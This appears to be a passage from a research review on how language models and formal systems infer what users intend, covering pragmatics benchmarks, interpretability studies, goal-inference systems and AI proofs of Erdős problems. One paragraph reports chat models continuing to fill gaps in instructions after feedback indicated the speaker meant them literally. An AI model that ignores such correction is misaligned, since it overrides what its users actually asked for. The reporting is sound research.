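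If conversation helps because a model reasons better in prose, the same model should read an ambiguous request differently when it has to answer in code. An example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) shows why it might: "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, the two readings differ by a pair of brackets, so the system has to choose one. In English, it could repeat the user's phrase above a list of films, and nobody would notice that it had chosen.

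Saparina and Lapata trained a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen3 4B, to write out each plausible interpretation of a request together with its answer. For ambiguous requests, the reward was the share of valid answers that the model found. For clear ones, it was the share of the model's answers that were correct. A model that returned only one of the two film queries would get 1/2, as would a model that answered a clear question with one correct query and one unnecessary one. The trained models found more of the valid answers than the alternatives did, both in conversational question answering and in SQL. So a system with formal outputs can learn to recognise that a request has several readings, even when the training data doesn't spell them out. But the two tasks used different questions, so the results can't show the effect of switching from prose to SQL. A model that lists the readings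 also doesn't necessarily know which one the user had in mind.

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) compares two kinds of output from the same models. Fifteen models answered questions about structured data, both directly and by writing a Python program to find the answer. Code was more accurate overall for 13 of them, and for all 15 when the question required filtering or combining data. Direct answers were more accurate for 10 of the 15 when the answer only had to be copied from the data. The questions did not test implied meaning, so these results show differences in calculation and lookup.

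In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three chat models followed building instructions, some of which left out details. One speaker expected them to fill the gaps from context. Without examples or advice, GPT did this in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%, so having to act instead of talk didn't prevent the inference. A second speaker meant her words literally, but the models often kept filling the gaps even after feedback suggested this was a mistake. Claude did so in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some of their success with the first speaker may therefore have come from a habit of filling gaps regardless of who was speaking.

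None of these experiments measures whether the form of the output changes how well a model infers intent.

### Can a prompt bring out an unused ability?

If a few sentences in a prompt improve a model's grasp of implied meaning, the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. Sato and colleagues gave models 520 multiple-choice questions on irony, metaphor, indirect requests, white lies and broken conversational maxims. Some prompts included a summary of Grice's theory and an instruction to reason with it. These prompts raised every model's accuracy over the better of two ordinary prompts, by 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.6 for phi-4. GPT-4o then scored above the human average. Merely naming a theory in the prompt raised larger models' accuracy by about one to three points.

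In the control conditions, telling models to think in line with graph theory or another unrelated theory tended to lower their scores. But Sato and colleagues also invented a theory, "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", which claims that meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. Its name alone often worked better than the names of the real theories. No control beat the full summaries, so the content of the theories probably helps, but part of the gain may come from a hint that the speaker means something unsaid. That hint would also help a person taking the test, but real users seldom provide it.

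Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested how models reply to indirect messages, which they sorted into those that seek information, those that seek guidance and those that express a feeling. For instance, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is a statement used to ask for help. When prompts made the implied intent explicit, people rated the models' replies as more relevant and of higher quality, and new participants in a follow-up chose these replies more often than the ordinary ones. Hota and Jokinen note that this does not purely measure the models' own competence, because the prompts supplied part of the interpretation. The result suggests that the models could write a suitable reply once they had the right interpretation. The older model tested by Yerukola and colleagues often failed to do so even when told the true intention.

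Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. In one item of the yes-or-no test, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears "You can't rely on it." GPT-4 answered no under all six wordings of the prompt. When it was given worked examples and wrote out its reasoning, it correctly answered yes under five of the six. Its overall score rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, level with the human average. Ruis and colleagues found no improvement when they tried the same method on two families of base models, so tuning may help a model use what it has already learned. *PragReST* (2026) proposes training models to reason this way using data they generate themselves.

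### How much is due to conversation?

On fixed-answer tests, more and better text seems to matter at least as much as chat-tuning. Tuning raised the score of Cohere's model by about ten points on the yes-or-no test, while OLMo-2 7B beat GPT-3 by 14 points with no tuning and a twenty-fifth of the parameters. The comparison is rough because the models differ in many ways, but it also shows that size alone can't explain the results. On ALTPRAG, a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters scored slightly higher than OLMo-2 7B, 6.48 against 6.13, after training on about nine times as much text. Size does help when the text stays the same, as Llama 3.1 70B won 66% of its comparisons with a smaller model from the same family. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) found that very small models improved when their training text grew from under 10 million to under 100 million tokens (words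 or pieces of words), though they still performed worse than children.

Chat-tuned models have a far larger advantage on written explanations. I don't think style explains all of it, since the base models made some plain errors that the tuned ones avoided, but no experiment has separated the effects of style and understanding.

The effect of conversation itself is even harder to estimate. Chat-tuning involves more than dialogue, and the only model here tuned on dialogue alone showed no visible gain from it. Base models have also already been trained on many conversations, so some of the apparent benefit of more text may come from conversation. Companies seldom release the base versions of their strongest models, so researchers must study this question on smaller or older ones.

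## Can intentions be inferred without conversation?

Language models are poor evidence on this question because even base models have trained on a great deal of conversation. Better evidence comes from infants and apes, who have had much less of it, and from adults who have lost most of their language. Programmers have also built systems that infer what a user wants from examples or movements, with no training on dialogue.

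### Helping without being asked

*Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, describes how 18-month-old infants responded when an adult had trouble with a task. In one task, the adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and reached for it without success. Infants often picked it up and handed it to him, although he hadn't asked for help and gave them nothing in return. They returned the peg less often when he threw it down on purpose, so they weren't just handing back whatever landed on the floor. Three young human-raised chimpanzees also handed an adult things he was reaching for, but they did not reliably help with other kinds of problem.

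The infants and chimpanzees had all grown up hearing speech, but they acted on this request without anyone putting it into words. The outstretched arm helped by pointing at what the person wanted. Someone who types "Delete old documents to free up space" gives no such cue about the files that have no backup.

Adults who lose their language provide a different kind of evidence. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, summarise research on global aphasia, a condition that leaves people able to produce and understand only a small set of words. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and manage complex social situations. The last of these would be hard without some idea of what other people believe and want. Brain imaging points the same way. The areas that respond when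 people read or hear sentences do not respond when they reason about somebody's state of mind. That task engages a separate set of areas, which neuroscientists call the theory of mind network. (*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, know or want, and to use it to predict what they do.)

Conversely, people with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the fact that pumpkins are usually orange. They struggle even when tested with pictures. Losing general knowledge is different from losing insight into other people, but it would still affect how well somebody understood a request. For example, a fluent speaker who no longer knew what a backup was would struggle to guess that you wanted to keep the files that had no backup.

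People may still need conversation, or at least benefit from it, to learn to read intentions, though they can later do so without words. Adults with aphasia usually had decades of conversation before their illness, and Mahowald and colleagues report that children whose access to language is delayed develop social reasoning late. The theory of mind network is also more active when people interpret jokes, sarcasm, indirect speech or implicatures than when they interpret literal language, so understanding a hint seems to require both that network and the language network.

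### Is good grammar separate from good use of language?

Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence to distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence covers word formation, grammar and the basic meanings of words. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. When we hear fluent speech, we assume a thinking person produced it. Mahowald and colleagues argue that this assumption serves us well with other people but misleads us about language models.

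Some of the evidence on grammar comes from BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A model trained on about as much text as a child might hear scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Functional skills were less consistent, and models often acquired them only through further training. For example, models can recognise "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English but, when told that the syntax is better, still have trouble concluding that the semantics must be better too.

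*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how quickly one model, OLMo 2, learned grammar and learned to reason about what others believe. The model passed 80% on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, within 25 billion tokens of training text. It took at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, where it has to predict what a character who has missed a change in the situation will do. Its performance on these tasks was erratic, and its results for characters with false beliefs got worse during training.

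The argument from brains may not apply to machines. The brain's division might result from biology, and nothing in the design of a language model forces it to divide its work the same way. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without such a division could in principle behave just as well, though they think a modular design is safer. They also accept that text contains so much about the world that a model trained only on language could acquire much of functional competence. So the distinction is a reason not to infer a grasp of intent from good grammar, but it doesn't rule out learning both from text.

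Implied meaning also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction, since Mahowald and colleagues say that some types of pragmatic reasoning may belong with formal competence and others with functional competence. They note that models trained on human feedback had become good at interpreting metaphors and polite deceits but were still weaker on sarcasm. Many of the failures they describe involve GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they don't show what current models can do. Some critics object to the neuroscience's reliance on brain imaging, and others object to separating the two competences at all.

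### Looking inside the models

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether formal and functional language abilities are separate inside five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as remembering which box contains the apple. For each task, they looked for the model's *circuit*, the smallest set of internal connections sufficient to do it.

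Suppose the task is to continue "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb like "are". Hanna and colleagues first run the model on "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is", and record its internal activity. They then run the original phrase, but replace the activity outside the proposed circuit with the activity recorded from the altered phrase. If the model still rates "are" as more likely than "is", the circuit must be producing that result. They accept a circuit when it recovers at least 85% of the full model's performance.

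They compared the circuits in two ways and got different results. The first measure was overlap, the fraction of connections in either circuit that appear in both. Median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both pairs of functional tasks and mixed pairs. Circuits for grammar therefore had little more in common with each other than with the rest, and the models had no single region for grammar like the one neuroscientists describe in people.

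The second measure was how well one task's circuit performed another task. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the new task as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model did on the altered input. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one, depending on which task the circuit came from. All of these scores are low, but when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster. They regard this measure as valid because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most.

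This modestly supports Mahowald and colleagues, but it doesn't bear directly on intentions. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because their method works best on tasks a model does well, and models are generally poor at social reasoning.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used larger models, which allowed them to include social reasoning. They gave six instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. The social tasks included inferring what somebody wants from their behaviour. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons (small processing units inside the model) that mattered most. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

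They then disrupted those neurons by replacing their activity with their activity on a different version of the problem. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% in other domains. The separation was sharpest for language, where disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% in other domains.

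Some of the similarity within domains is unsurprising, since nine of the 20 formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic or simple equations, and tasks in one domain tend to share vocabulary. But GPT-2, an old model that could represent the words but not do the reasoning, separated language from everything else without separating the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that shared vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. The effect was smallest for social reasoning. Disrupting the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% elsewhere, so the neurons for one social task may matter less to others.

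Han and colleagues count understanding computer code as formal reasoning. In these models, then, the neurons most important for social reasoning were largely different from those most important for grammar or for code. Neither a well-written reply nor a program that runs is good evidence that a model has worked out what somebody wants.

However, none of the 46 tasks tests implicature, or implied meaning. A model may handle a hint like "This soup needs salt" through language skills alone, without using whatever lets it infer a goal from behaviour. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) investigated this possibility across 48 models. Accuracy on theory of mind tests had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on tests of implied meaning. Theory of mind scores also predicted implied meaning scores better than general language scores did.

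In 20 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the units whose activity differed most between stories that require reasoning about someone's mind and stories that don't. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer, and the question is where Tom will look first. A comparison story involves an out-of-date bus timetable, so the information is false but the question isn't about anyone's belief. Switching these units off lowered accuracy on both theory of mind tests and tests of implied meaning, and lowered it more than switching off the same number of other units did. The researchers found no reliable fall on the general language tests.

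The researchers call this evidence suggestive. They predicted that switching off the units would damage the handling of implied meaning more than general language ability, but the data did not support this. Switching off the units identified using stories about communication, which might be expected to matter most here, did not have the predicted effect either. Switching off some sets of units also made models worse at tracking which object is where, so part of what the two abilities share may just be a record of the situation. Still, if the finding holds up, reading a hint and inferring a goal from behaviour are partly the same skill in a language model, and a model could get better at one by practising the other.

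### Reasoning from the user's choice of example

A program synthesiser can infer intent from examples, without conversation, but a great many programs usually fit the few examples a user provides. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who wants to turn "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman". A program that prints "Mr Feynman" whatever the name would satisfy the example. One earlier system avoided such fixed text, so it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and its program then turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

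Pu and colleagues' solution was to treat the examples as a message from someone trying to be helpful. They used the *Rational Speech Acts* model, which puts reasoning like Grice's into mathematical form. It has three parts:

- A *literal listener* accepts every program that fits the example and treats them all as equally likely.
- A *speaker* wants the listener to find a particular program, so it prefers examples that would lead the literal listener there.
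- A *pragmatic listener* hears an example and works backwards to the program for which that speaker would most probably have chosen it.

With h for a program and D for the examples, the three parts are:

L₀(h | D) ∝ 1 if h fits D, and 0 otherwise

S₁(D | h) ∝ L₀(h | D)

L₁(h | D) ∝ S₁(D | h)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". At each step, one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

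Suppose a user wants a pattern that describes certain strings of 0s and 1s, and gives the string 01 as an example. The pattern is either 0+1{1}, which means one or more 0s followed by exactly one 1, or 0+1*, which means one or more 0s followed by any number of 1s, including none. Both fit 01. The only other example the user could have given is 011, which fits just the second pattern. Before seeing the example, the synthesiser treats the two patterns as equally likely.

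| | 0+1{1} | 0+1* |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, given 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener, given 011 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the speaker gives 01 for this pattern | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener, given 01 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The first two rows show only which patterns fit. In the third row, a speaker who wants 0+1{1} has to give 01, because 011 doesn't fit. A speaker who wants 0+1* can give either, but the literal listener would always pick the right pattern from 011 and only half the time from 01. The speaker chooses in proportion to these probabilities, so the chance of 01 is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. The pragmatic listener then compares the chance of seeing 01 under each pattern, which is 1 for 0+1{1} and 1/3 for 0+1*, and gives 0+1{1} a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. The listener favors 0+1{1} because a user who wanted to allow several 1s would probably have shown an example with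 several.

The answer depends on which other examples the user could have given. If 011 had not been available, 01 would not have helped the listener choose between the patterns, and each would have kept a probability of 1/2. If the user could also have given 001, which fits both patterns, the probability of 0+1{1} would be 2/3 instead of 3/4. The model also assumes that the user picks examples to be informative. Someone who typed 01 because it was the first string that came to mind would mislead it.

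### Does this help real users?

Pu and colleagues tested the method on people who had to get a robot to reproduce a pattern of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. There were 17,976 possible programs and 343 possible single examples, each a symbol in a square. Each time the participant placed a symbol, the robot displayed its best guess at the whole pattern. One robot was a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one. Participants worked through ten patterns with each robot, in random order, and knew the robots only by their colours.

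The 48 participants included in the analysis needed on average 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier. Several described marking the corners or outline of a pattern and letting the pragmatic robot fill in the rest. With the literal robot, they also had to place pebbles outside the pattern to show where it stopped.

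Participants were about as efficient as the mathematical speaker that the pragmatic robot assumes when they worked with that robot, and less efficient when they worked with the literal one. Pu and colleagues conclude that people naturally expect a listener to be pragmatic and find it hard to communicate when it isn't. This would explain some of the frustration of using formal systems, because users choose their examples carefully and the system ignores that choice.

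The comparison with a literal listener may overstate the method's advantage, because most synthesisers already prefer some of the programs that fit over others. Pu and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that favours patterns with fewer symbols and fewer kinds of symbol. When the mathematical speaker took the place of people, the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 symbols on average, compared with 3.8 for the rule. The pragmatic method was still slightly better and didn't require anyone to write a rule for this particular task, but a simple rule might provide most of the benefit.

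The pragmatic robot was not trained on conversation or on any data from users. It took symbols as input and produced a pattern. It did exchange turns with users, however, because they could see each guess and correct it. The experiment therefore shows that a system can infer, without language, some of what a user leaves unsaid, though both robots in it received feedback. The current method also requires the computer to list every possible program and example, which is infeasible for ordinary programming.

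### Inferring a goal from actions and words together

People often give instructions in the middle of a task. If someone carrying a tray says "Can you get the door?", you look at where they are heading to tell which door they mean. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), a system that similarly uses a person's actions to interpret their instructions. It is designed to help a person whose goal it isn't given.

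Inverse planning works backward from a person's actions to the goals that would explain them. CLIPS assumes that the person has worked out a joint plan for both parties, is carrying out their own share of it, and may mention some of the assistant's share aloud. It also assumes that people mostly take efficient routes to their goals, so if someone walks away from the blue gem, it becomes a less likely goal.

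Let g be a goal and π a joint plan for reaching it. At each step t, let s be the state of the world, d the person's decision whether to speak, u what they say and aʰ what they do. Leaving out a factor for how the world changes, which is the same for every goal, CLIPS calculates:

P(g, π | observations) ∝ P(g, π) × ∏ₜ [P(uₜ, dₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aʰₜ | sₜ, π)]

It multiplies how likely each goal and plan was beforehand by how well the plan explains each thing the person said and did. It then adds up the results over all the plans for a goal to get the probability of that goal.

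Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is equally likely to want a yellow gem or a blue one. They walk left, which has a probability of 0.8 if they want the yellow gem and 0.4 if they want the blue one. They then ask for a red key, which has a probability of 0.5 if they want the yellow gem and 0.25 if they want the blue one. Either action alone would make them twice as likely to want the yellow gem as the blue one. Together, the actions make them four times as likely to want it, so the probability that they want the yellow gem is 0.8.

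The formula includes the person's actions but not those of the assistant, CLIPS. If CLIPS counted its own behaviour as evidence about the joint plan, its past inactivity would suggest that the plan didn't need its help, and it would stay inactive.

To decide what to do, CLIPS looks for the action with the lowest expected cost:

a* = argmin E[Q(s, aʰ, aʳ)]

Here aʳ is an action open to the assistant, Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after that action, and E averages over the goals and plans according to their probabilities. The action with the lowest expected cost may differ from the best action for the most likely goal. Suppose the probability is 0.7 that the person wants the yellow gem and 0.3 that they want the blue one. Opening one door leaves a cost of 4 if they want the yellow gem and 20 if they want the blue one, so the expected cost is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8. Opening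 another door leaves costs of 7 and 8, for an expected cost of 7.3, so it is the better choice even though the first door is better for the more likely goal. CLIPS did something similar when a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two. It chose the one that led to both gems the person might want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system in two settings. Doors, Keys & Gems is a grid puzzle with 30 problems, in which the person wants one of four gems and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. VirtualHome simulates a household and has 25 problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out that it should bring three of each.

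The comparison systems included versions of CLIPS that used only the person's actions or only their words. Literal listeners used a language model to interpret the instruction but did not use the person's actions. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was tested only on the puzzle. The 100 human participants also did only the puzzle, where they judged the person's goal and chose how the robot should help.

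| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help | Recall of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doors, Keys & Gems** | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal listener (better version) | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| **VirtualHome** | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
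| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of the assistant's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that it made. The literal listeners have no score for the goal because they interpret the command without estimating the user's goal. A perfect score for the goal was impossible because in some problems the evidence fits several goals equally well.

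CLIPS also agreed closely with people about which goals were likely, with a correlation of 0.93 between its estimates and their average ratings in the puzzle. The plans that the other methods produced were between 1.26 and 1.68 times as long, and cost the person between 1.18 and 1.58 times as much effort. (These figures come from simulated partners, and GPT-4V is not among them.)

A blind guess among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so watching the person's actions in the puzzle was hardly better than guessing. Their words were much more informative. Watching was enough in the infants' case because the adult's reach showed exactly what he wanted, whereas someone who walks past several keys reveals much less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also varied how much the actions and the instruction each revealed, so the gap between the two reflects the problems they wrote. A better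 conclusion is probably that each source fills gaps in the other, since CLIPS used both and did best in both settings.

### How far the comparison goes

The GPT-4V result is dated, since GPT-4V was an early model of its kind. It also had to answer without worked examples, and for each problem it saw only the last frame of an animation that the human participants watched. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because the puzzle requires spatial reasoning and planning over several steps. If so, its score is weak evidence of whether it could infer intentions in an ordinary exchange. Newer chat models do use context to complete instructions, as they did in the building task of *When Contextual Inference Fails*. That study used a different task and did not test CLIPS, so the two sets of results can't be ranked against each other.

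CLIPS is also only partly formal. It turns part of a possible plan into a symbolic command, such as one to hand over a red key, and a language model estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words they used. This lets it handle many phrasings that no programmer foresaw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose base models to make these estimates, because base models spread their probabilities more widely over different phrasings. The language model had therefore learned from ordinary text but had not been trained to converse, and the reasoning about goals took place outside it.

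The most serious limit is that both systems can infer only goals that somebody has defined in advance. Programmers had listed the four gems and the household tasks, and CLIPS checked every one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working once there are too many goals, plans and commands, and they propose sampling the likeliest ones instead. That would save time, but somebody would still have to define what the system may sample from. Somebody also had to define the pragmatic synthesiser's 17,976 programs. Both systems can work out which of the listed possibilities a person has in mind, which is a real part of grasping intent, though whether it amounts to understanding is a separate question. Given the request to delete old documents, such a system would spare the thesis only if a programmer had already thought of backups.

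## What happens when a formal answer is correct but misses what was meant?

In mathematics, people can check whether a proof is valid, often by computer, separately from whether it answers the question somebody meant to ask. If a valid proof still disappoints the person who posed the problem, the mistake must be in how somebody stated or read the problem, since the reasoning is sound.

### What a proof assistant certifies

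A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. All the formal work described here uses Lean, a proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are computer code. Someone first writes the statement of a theorem, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. A person or an AI system then replaces "sorry" with a proof, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few standard axioms.

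The kernel checks only the formal statement, not the sentence in a book or on a website that the statement is supposed to express, so it can't detect a mistake in the *formalisation*, the translation of that sentence into the formal language. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, therefore distinguish the kernel's check from semantic review, in which somebody asks whether the formal statement preserves the intended mathematics. They add that the kernel's acceptance doesn't show that a result is new or significant.

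*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes an open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, gives the example of 1/2 × 2. Lean accepts the answer 1 if the numbers are fractions. It also accepts 0 if they are natural numbers, because Lean drops the remainder when dividing natural numbers, so 1/2 equals 0. Both answers are correct in Lean, but hardly anybody who asks what 1/2 × 2 is wants 0.

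The same thing happens in research problems. One definition in the collection was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + x + x². It required an odd coefficient for every power of x, but powers that don't appear in a polynomial have a coefficient of 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all polynomials that met it would then have been true, and easy to prove, because there weren't any. The corrected definition stops at the highest power that appears.

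### Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects them on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site still listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think and works in natural language, as does the component that checks its answers.

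Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then went through them, starting with a quick filter by people who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas and ending with a careful review by experts. They found 12 answers ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
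| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Technically correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 successes already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had located the published solution in five of those cases and had apparently found one independently in three. The remaining five successes seemed to be new, though three of them solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues don't think any of these five would merit a research paper by itself.

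The 137 flawed answers are mathematical failures and give little evidence of whether Aletheia understood the questions. The 63 valid answers give more, and 50 of them (79%) answered a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose.

However, Aletheia may have misread far fewer than 79% of the problems, because a misreading can turn a hard problem into an easy one, which an agent is more likely to solve. If Aletheia had misread 100 of the 700 problems and solved its own version of 50 of those, but solved only 13 of the 600 it read correctly, it would have produced the same 50 misses and 13 successes while misreading only one problem in seven. The real rate of misreading is unknown, because nobody can tell from failed proofs, or from answers that Aletheia's checker rejected, how often the agent had read the problem correctly.

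### Why 50 valid answers missed the point

According to Feng and colleagues, most of the misses came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Aletheia had not received those explanations. One of the terms was "convolution", a way of combining two sequences into a third by multiplying pairs of terms and adding the products. Additive convolution uses pairs whose positions add up to a given number, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs whose positions multiply to give it. If every term is 1 and the positions start at 1, the additive result at position 6 is 5, because five ordered pairs of positions add up to 6 (1 and 5, 2 and 4, and so on). The Dirichlet result is 4, because four ordered pairs multiply to 6. A proof about one kind of convolution therefore usually doesn't apply to the other.

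In other cases the problem was worded incorrectly, because either the website or Erdős himself had copied something wrongly or left something out.

Erdős himself made a slip in stating Problem 75, which is about graphs, or networks of points with links between some of them. It asks about colouring the points so that no two linked points have the same colour. Can a graph require ℵ₁ colours, an uncountably infinite number, if, for every ε > 0, each large enough finite part with n points contains more than n^(1−ε) points with no links between them? Aletheia correctly derived the answer "yes" from a theorem published in 2020, and the problem as stated wasn't trivial.

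Feng and colleagues discovered that this wasn't the intended problem only after consulting outside experts. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, though he had stated it correctly in two other papers. Feng and colleagues explain that a stronger version of the problem was missing the condition that the graph must also have no more than ℵ₁ points. A different DeepMind model had already solved that version as printed, using a graph with more points than the condition allows.

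### Poor grasp of intent, or missing information?

Feng and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 misses had each cause. If "most" came from conventions Aletheia had not been given, it lacked information about what the problem meant in at least 26 cases. A mathematician who had never visited the website might have chosen the wrong kind of convolution too. Problem 75 is similar. Nothing in the sentence on the website revealed the error, though someone who compared Erdős's papers could have found it.

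I don't think missing information excuses all of these misses, though. Feng and colleagues report that the unintended readings often led to trivial solutions, but Erdős was asking other mathematicians for something he couldn't easily prove. A reader who assumes, as Grice's hearer does, that the speaker is cooperating would take a two-line answer as a sign of having misread the question and look for another reading. If one meaning of "convolution" makes a problem trivial and the other makes it hard, Erdős probably meant the hard one, and a reader can infer that without being told the site's conventions.

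So in some of the 50, Aletheia probably failed to infer the intent from evidence it did have. It is impossible to say how many, because "often" could mean fifteen or forty. Running Aletheia again with the site's conventions in the prompt would help separate the causes. Any misses that disappeared would have been due to missing information, while any trivial answers that remained would be better evidence that Aletheia grasps intent poorly.

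The standard for judging intent is also less strict than the standard for proof. Erdős died in 1996, so experts have to infer what he meant from his other papers and from which questions would have been worth asking. If they count a trivial solution as evidence that a reading was unintended, it isn't surprising that unintended readings tend to have trivial solutions.

### How people and machines settled problem 728

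Aletheia worked alone and in prose. A chat model and a formal system together produced the first AI solution of problem 728, and people were also unsure whether that solution answered the right question.

A factorial, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Problem 728 is to find how large a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! exactly. Read literally, the problem has an easy answer. If a and b both equal n, the two products are the same, so one divides the other, and a + b − n equals n, which can be as large as you like. Erdős must have intended a restriction that excludes such answers, but the statement on the website didn't make clear what it was.

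According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof in Lean on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's language model, had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean-based system, had produced a formal proof based on it. The proof settled one version of the problem. People on the Erdős Problems website's forum pointed out how vague the problem was, agreed to treat the proof as a partial result, and identified the version they thought Erdős had meant.

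On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It answered that it could. Aristotle ran on the new argument and finished a formal proof on 6 January. The final theorem holds for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2. It states that there are infinitely many choices of a, b and n for which the division works, a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, and

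C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n

The upper limit of (1 − ε)n excludes the easy answer in which a and b equal n.

The AI systems therefore did the mathematics, with GPT-5.2 Pro finding the arguments and Aristotle producing proofs that Lean could check. Forum members decided which problem needed solving. Barreto ran the systems and gave the forum's version to GPT-5.2 Pro. For a while others believed that he had also passed on somebody's mathematical idea, but he explained that he hadn't. Another forum member searched the literature and found no earlier solution. Boris Alexeev then used Aristotle to simplify the proof, and Sothanaphan turned the result into readable mathematics with much help from ChatGPT.

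Mathematicians on the forum recognised this as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully solved autonomously. That description fits the proof but not the choice of reading. GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument in a day once Barreto told it which version people wanted, so on 4 January it had lacked the right reading rather than the mathematical ability. It is unclear whether it could have worked out that reading unaided, because Sothanaphan's account doesn't mention anyone asking it to try.

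### How often is a formal statement wrong?

*Formal Conjectures* calls a formal statement a misformalisation if it doesn't faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. Its contributors have fixed 291 of them, which they divide according to where the fault lay:

| Source of the fault | Example | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: the original text was accurate and explicit | Requiring an odd coefficient for every power of x | 252 |
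| Underspecified text: the author left out what experts take for granted | Including small values of N in a question about large N | 23 |
| Source: the original text didn't express what its author intended | Problem 728 | 16 |

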